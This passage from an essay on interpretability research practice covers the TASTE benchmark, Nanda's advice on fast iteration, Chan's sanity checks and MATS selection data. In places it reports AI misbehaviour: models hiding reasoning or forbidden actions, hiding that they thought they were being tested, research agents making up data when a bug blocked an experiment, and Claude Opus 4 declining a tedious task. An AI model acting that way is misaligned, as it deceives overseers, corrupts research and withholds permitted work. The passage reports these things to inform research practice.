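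The two sides disagree about whether better scores on such tests count as progress before anyone can put the results to practical use. The team's experience with SAEs is a reason for caution, but reconstruction was an unusually weak measure. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. This problem was found without a practical task. The history of SAEs therefore supports using both practical tasks and stricter measures of understanding, which Gao also wants.

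*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) raises the opposite worry about practical tasks. Studying a model's internals takes a lot of resources, and if the results are judged against those of methods that need fewer, researchers will continue whatever work scored well, even if nobody understands the model any better.

### Anthropic changes course

By December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team had also shifted towards work expected to be useful sooner. One of several reasons Lindsey gave was that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey also cited the need to investigate incidents in which models had attacked real computer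 systems or tried to hide forbidden actions.

Nanda's team solved the shutdown case quickly with simple methods because Gemini had written down its confusion. If models do this less often, simple methods will be harder to rely on, and researchers will need better ways to read activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. During safety checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that such descriptions can be false and that researchers cannot trace them to particular parts of the activations.

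The similar choices of two leading teams are only weak evidence that full understanding is out of reach, because both teams work for companies with models to monitor and they influence each other. Lindsey, for example, commented on a draft of *A Pragmatic Vision*. A university group with no models to release might reasonably choose differently.

### Can AI judge what is worth doing?

A beginner without a mentor might ask a language model which direction to pursue. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of safety experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four people on each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

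The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who reported strong confidence had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and the model has to pick the one the researcher scored higher. The team estimates that other researchers would pick the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the rest were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would often score five points above or below 50%, so small differences mean little.

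In the middle of a project, a researcher mostly chooses between ways to tackle the same question, and models were particularly bad at this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals addressed the same question. Models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question most directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised scores on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

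The researchers often disagreed with one another too. Baig and colleagues found that the researchers' preferences matched only 53% of the time before discussion and 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences they held with strong confidence after the discussion. A student who relies on a mentor's judgement, as Nanda advises, might therefore get different advice from another mentor, at least about proposals of similar quality. The researchers had only about six minutes per proposal before the discussion, and a reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that they had the resources to form a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better.

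A model asked for a verdict on a single idea may be too lenient or too harsh, depending on the prompt. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), an older open model, Llama 3.3 70B, approved every proposal that experts considered sound but rejected only 5% of the unsound ones. A harsher prompt raised that to 56%, but the model then also rejected about a quarter of the sound proposals.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals based on literature published up to 2025, then compared the proposals with papers from 2026. The models chose many of the same problems and methods as human researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. In a blind review, experts thought the models' proposals were less likely to succeed than the published work, and gave the lowest ratings to those that resembled no human paper. However, the main score rewards agreement with the field, so in 2024 a model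 could have done well on it by proposing more work on SAEs.

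## Moving fast, and the timed research tasks at MATS

Nanda values speed a lot in people he might hire. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (Nanda, 2025), he estimates that the best researchers he has worked with get more than twice as much done as the merely good ones. He attributes this partly to good prioritisation and partly to productivity, by which he doesn't mean exhausting hours or cutting corners. Much of his advice is about shortening the time between having an idea and seeing a result.

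### Shortening the feedback loop

A researcher usually starts a project confused and uses each result to choose the next experiment. Many of these experiments have to happen one after another, so shortening each run helps more than running more of them in parallel. If a researcher needs 30 experiments in a row, each with a two-hour run and 15 minutes of thought, the total is 67.5 hours. With ten-minute runs, it falls to 12.5 hours. After that, faster runs matter less because the researcher already spends more time thinking than waiting.

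Nanda recommends testing code on the smallest possible model, and training on a little data to look for early signs of success before starting a full run. He also recommends notebooks, which let a researcher run code in small pieces. In *You and Your Research Agent*, the interpretability company Goodfire explains that a researcher using a notebook can load a large model once and, after a trivial error, rerun only the broken piece. With a script, the researcher would have to load everything again.

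Early in a project, he prefers flexible tools to efficient ones. A table of raw results that the researcher can plot in any way is more useful than software with a fixed set of charts. Later, if the project needs many training runs of the same kind, a purpose-built library can be worth the effort.

In the project on the end-of-turn marker, the researcher might debug the patching code using five pairs of prompts and a one-billion-parameter model, then move to a nine-billion-parameter model. The small model is good for finding bugs but less useful for rejecting the hypothesis, because the larger model may do things the smaller one can't.

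Nanda also suggests logging time for a day or two and asking how each task could have gone faster. He thinks inefficiencies are often easy to fix once someone notices them. A researcher who finds that they format the same plot by hand six times a day can write a function for it or ask a language model to write one. He warns against using the log as a reason to feel guilty.

### Finding out early that an idea is doomed

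Researchers can lose weeks or months on a direction that was never going to work, so Nanda asks how he could find out as quickly as possible that a direction is doomed. During exploration, he looks for the assumption that makes the topic interesting, and in the understanding stage, for something the hypothesis confidently predicts. He then runs the crudest experiment that could prove that assumption or prediction wrong, and often prefers several crude experiments from different angles to one elaborate one.

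For example, if the end-of-turn marker holds a summary the model needs, replacing the marker's activations with their average over many unrelated prompts should make the reply worse. The researcher could try this on ten prompts in an afternoon. If the replies stay the same, that is evidence against the hypothesis, although a second copy of the information might be stored elsewhere in the model.

Crude tests will sometimes reject good ideas, but they can still be worth running. Suppose three ideas in ten are good and a full investigation of each idea takes 20 days. Investigating all ten takes 200 days, or about 67 days per success. Now add a half-day test that catches 80% of the bad ideas but wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. On average, 2.7 good ideas and 1.4 bad ones survive:

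10 × 0.5 + 4.1 × 20 = 87 days, or about 32 days per success

Even a test that rejected half of the good ideas would bring the figure down to 42 days. But these calculations hold only if there is always another idea to try. A student with a single assigned project loses much more from a false rejection and should try a second test before giving up.

Nanda gives beginners rough time limits. They should start with two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each. If they learn nothing in two hours, they should change approach, and after two or three dead ends they can change problem. Later they should work in sprints of one or two weeks and move on after each one unless the project looks truly promising.

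### Acting without knowing the right next step

A researcher can follow all this advice and still not know what to do next. Nanda, who trained as a pure mathematician, says he has struggled with this and misses working with "pure, universal truth". He thinks that in practice there is no right answer to find, so the researcher has to make a best guess from noisy evidence, act on it, and notice if it stops looking like the best option.

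A reader of his September 2025 guide asked whether to spend hours, days or weeks choosing an area of AI safety before learning the basics of one. Nanda replied that trying some of the basics is one of the best ways to choose. He added that newcomers often obsess over finding the optimal thing to do and forget that they need to do something. The reader recognised the problem because they had repeatedly found articles that recommended doing something else.

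Nanda thinks a beginner's bad decisions do little harm, because most of the value of early work is in what the beginner learns. This is convincing for a three-day project that nobody else will see, but less so for someone who has left a job and has six months of savings, or who publishes a false result that other people build on. Beginners also have to recognise a bad decision to learn from it. Nanda asks them to spend at least an hour after each small project going over what worked, what didn't and what they would change.

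### Speed against care

Nanda acknowledges that people who rush can introduce bugs that cost them time later. He calls this a hard balance and mostly recommends trying things and seeing how they go. He adds that some ways of going faster, such as choosing better experiments, don't require less care. In the September guide he says researchers should know when to write good code and when a hack will do, which leaves the difficult decision to them. It may help to ask how much of the work a bug would affect. The next few plots will probably reveal a mistake in one exploratory plot, but a mistake in the function that scores every experiment can spoil the whole project.

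The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan gave more specific advice in 2026. Chan most often tells junior researchers to do quick sanity checks, such as looking at the averages and spread of the data, a typical example and the outliers. For studies of AI agents, Chan recommends counting how often the agents try to use a tool and how often they succeed, having seen many experiments in which the software around the model was broken. For studies of reasoning models, Chan recommends checking how long the reasoning is. Chan has worked on research in which the reasoning was switched off by accident.

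In theoretical work, the equivalent is a small concrete example. Chan mentions the KL divergence, a common measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which people might mistake for a true distance. Two coins are enough to show that it isn't one. If one coin is fair and the other lands heads 90% of the time, the divergence in each direction is:

fair to biased: 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

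biased to fair: 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

A distance would be the same both ways.

Chan's example from language models is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023. Chan looked at a response in which Claude Opus 4 called writing out every move "extremely tedious and error prone" and declined to do it, but showed that it could write the algorithm that solves the puzzle. Reading that one response was enough to see that the model scored zero because it refused the task, while a researcher who saw only the score might conclude that it couldn't solve the puzzle.

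Chan also describes how someone can take the advice too far. They sit down for a five-minute check, and three hours later they are building a huge data pipeline so that an AI can classify every variable they can think of. Even spending half an hour having a model grade every output may be premature if searching for a few phrases would reveal the same problem. Chan deliberately gives up some rigour for speed, since these checks are meant to catch obvious errors, not to answer every objection.

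The crosscoder team worked in a similar order, looking through the suspicious components before it developed its more laborious test.

### AI agents and the time spent checking

AI agents shorten the loop further, because they can write and run the code and try several approaches at once. But Goodfire found in 2025 that its agents were too optimistic. They sometimes made up data when a bug blocked an experiment, and they accepted a perfect score that came from an error. Goodfire used other models as critics, but the main bottleneck was still the time people had to check results. If an agent cuts each run to ten minutes but the researcher then needs an hour to check and interpret the result, the 30 experiments above take 35 hours instead of 12.5.

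Agents can do some of this checking. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a 12-week study in which agents run by 35 laboratories wrote research and reviewed one another's work. The agents checked work reliably when they ran the code, but produced few new ideas. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. A person who delegates the work still has to understand it. In *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, the research institute Ai2 says that someone who delegates a data analysis needs to know which methods and files the agent used and whether the results can be reproduced.

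### Twelve hours, two weeks, twelve weeks

In his MATS stream, Nanda uses timed research tasks, first to select people and then to train them. He asks applicants for a piece of research, while most MATS applicants go through a central process. For the Winter 2027 programme, MATS asked for written answers and a 20-minute reasoning test, and some applicants in its empirical track then took a coding assessment of three to five hours.

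In the application round due 29 August 2025, applicants chose a problem in mechanistic interpretability and spent about 12 hours on it, or 20 at most. They could study the field beforehand for as long as they liked, and had up to two extra hours to write a summary. Nanda encouraged them to use language models because he wanted to see how they would do with the tools they'd use in practice, but he said he would reject documents that read like "LLM slop". The general rule for MATS's *Summer 2026* programme is stricter. Applicants may not use a language model to write any part of an application unless a particular test or form allows it.

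Ideally, Nanda learns something new from an application. The applicant identifies a hypothesis, gathers evidence for and against it, and explains the result clearly. Nanda says he looks for clear writing, good taste in choosing problems and making decisions, technical skill, truth-seeking, scepticism and pragmatism. The 12-hour limit also tests speed, which he doesn't list. An applicant who spends nine hours on their first idea has three left to question it and write it up.

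About 32 people then entered a paid five-week online phase. The first three weeks were part-time, and participants read, attended talks and worked together on projects lasting a few days. They chose how to spend this time, so prioritising and acting under uncertainty were part of the exercise. The last two weeks were a full-time research sprint in pairs, and Nanda chose people for the next phase largely based on how they did in the sprint. With about eight places, roughly three in four would not get through, and he warned applicants that some people find this very stressful.

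The competition could tempt people to exaggerate. Nanda says he would much rather see a well-analysed negative result than a poorly supported positive one, so participants who believe him have a reason to be honest. Two weeks is also too short to show how someone copes with a project that goes badly for months.

The last phase was 12 weeks in Berkeley, where each pair wrote a paper. Nanda met each pair for an hour and a half a week, with some messages in between. That is 18 hours of meetings, compared with about 960 hours of work by the pair if both worked the 40-hour week that MATS expects. He mainly uses the meetings to share his research taste, by helping pairs choose a problem, abandon a dead end or think of alternative explanations. The pairs have to manage their own daily pace. Past scholars have told him that he is good at finding flaws in their work but expects independence and can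 be blunt.

The summer 2026 round had the same structure. According to *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025), applications closed on 23 December 2025, about 32 people would work online from 2 February to 6 March, and about eight would start the 12-week phase on 1 June. MATS still lists Nanda as a mentor, now based in London.

Other parts of MATS value similar qualities. Its empirical track looks for people who can iterate quickly and have enough taste to know which experiments are worth running. MATS doesn't attribute this to Nanda's post, and many machine learning employers would ask for the same. Arthur Conmy, a former scholar of Nanda's who now works at Anthropic and has his own MATS stream, considers fast execution highly important. He says on his MATS page that it is easier for him to steer a project than to teach someone to execute fast from scratch. He also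 interviews participants in Nanda's sprint whom Nanda doesn't take.

### What became of the participants

By August 2025, Nanda had mentored 50 junior researchers over three years and supervised more than 30 papers through MATS. He says in one place that all, and in another that almost all, recent scholars who reached the final phase had published at a top machine-learning conference as joint first author. Seven former scholars were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies, and two led research teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Five of the eight scholars in one 2025 cohort had minimal experience of mechanistic interpretability when they started.

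People who left after the online phase also did well. In the same cohort, five of them found other MATS mentors through taking part, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. The median participant rated the phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. For that rating, participants had to guess how valuable the alternative would have been, after already putting weeks of work into the phase.

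These outcomes are impressive, but they can't show how much Nanda taught anyone. He chose the scholars after watching them do research twice, so he picked people who were already good at it or learned unusually fast. They also had a stipend, a partner and a well-known co-author. Nanda credits better language models for a good part of the improvement he has seen between groups of scholars. Good careers are also common across the programme, since MATS reports that 75% of all pre-2026 alumni work in AI safety or security.

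Comparing the people who narrowly got into the final phase with those who narrowly missed it would help, but each group would have only a few people per round. Some of those who missed it also received Nanda's help with a paper, so the difference between the groups would be smaller than the effect of his teaching.

### Clues from the selection data

An unsigned analysis of MATS selection data, dated 10 May 2026, is relevant to whether a research task is a sensible way to choose people. In three cohorts, a randomly chosen successful applicant had a 70–78% chance of having scored higher on a standard coding test than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Yet among people who got in, the scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of their work. Everything in the applications together explained 8–34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort.

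This doesn't prove that coding skill is unimportant. Mentors rate only the people who get in, and if most of them did well on the test, the differences between their scores may be too small to matter. The results give some reason to look at how applicants do research as well as how they code. But the analyst did not test whether Nanda's task predicts ratings any better, and left Nanda's stream out of the comparisons between streams because Nanda runs his own process.

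Nanda's trainees do appear in MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, which is part of the same analysis. For summer 2026, 23 of them also went through the central process, in which language models scored applications. The table shows how many people in each group were later ranked by at least one mentor's stream as someone it might take.

| Group in the empirical track | People | Ranked by a stream |
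|---|---|---|
| All who reached review by mentors | 791 | 147 (19%) |
| Nanda trainees who passed the central screen | 9 | 5 (56%) |
| Nanda trainees who failed it | 14 | 8 (57%) |
| Others who failed it and had no special route | 892 | 0 |

On these figures, the central screen gave mentors no useful information about Nanda's trainees, since those who failed it did as well as those who passed. But the 57% is based on only 14 people, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 33% to 79%. Nanda may also have ranked some or all of the eight himself, in which case the figure mostly shows that his criteria differ from the central screen's. The page also appears to contain an error, since it gives the trainees who failed an average score of 2.12 but describes them as clearly below a cut-off of 0.00. Mentors had not yet rated anyone in the summer 2026 cohort when the analyst compiled the data, so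 the analyst could not compare the trainees' work with that of the other fellows.
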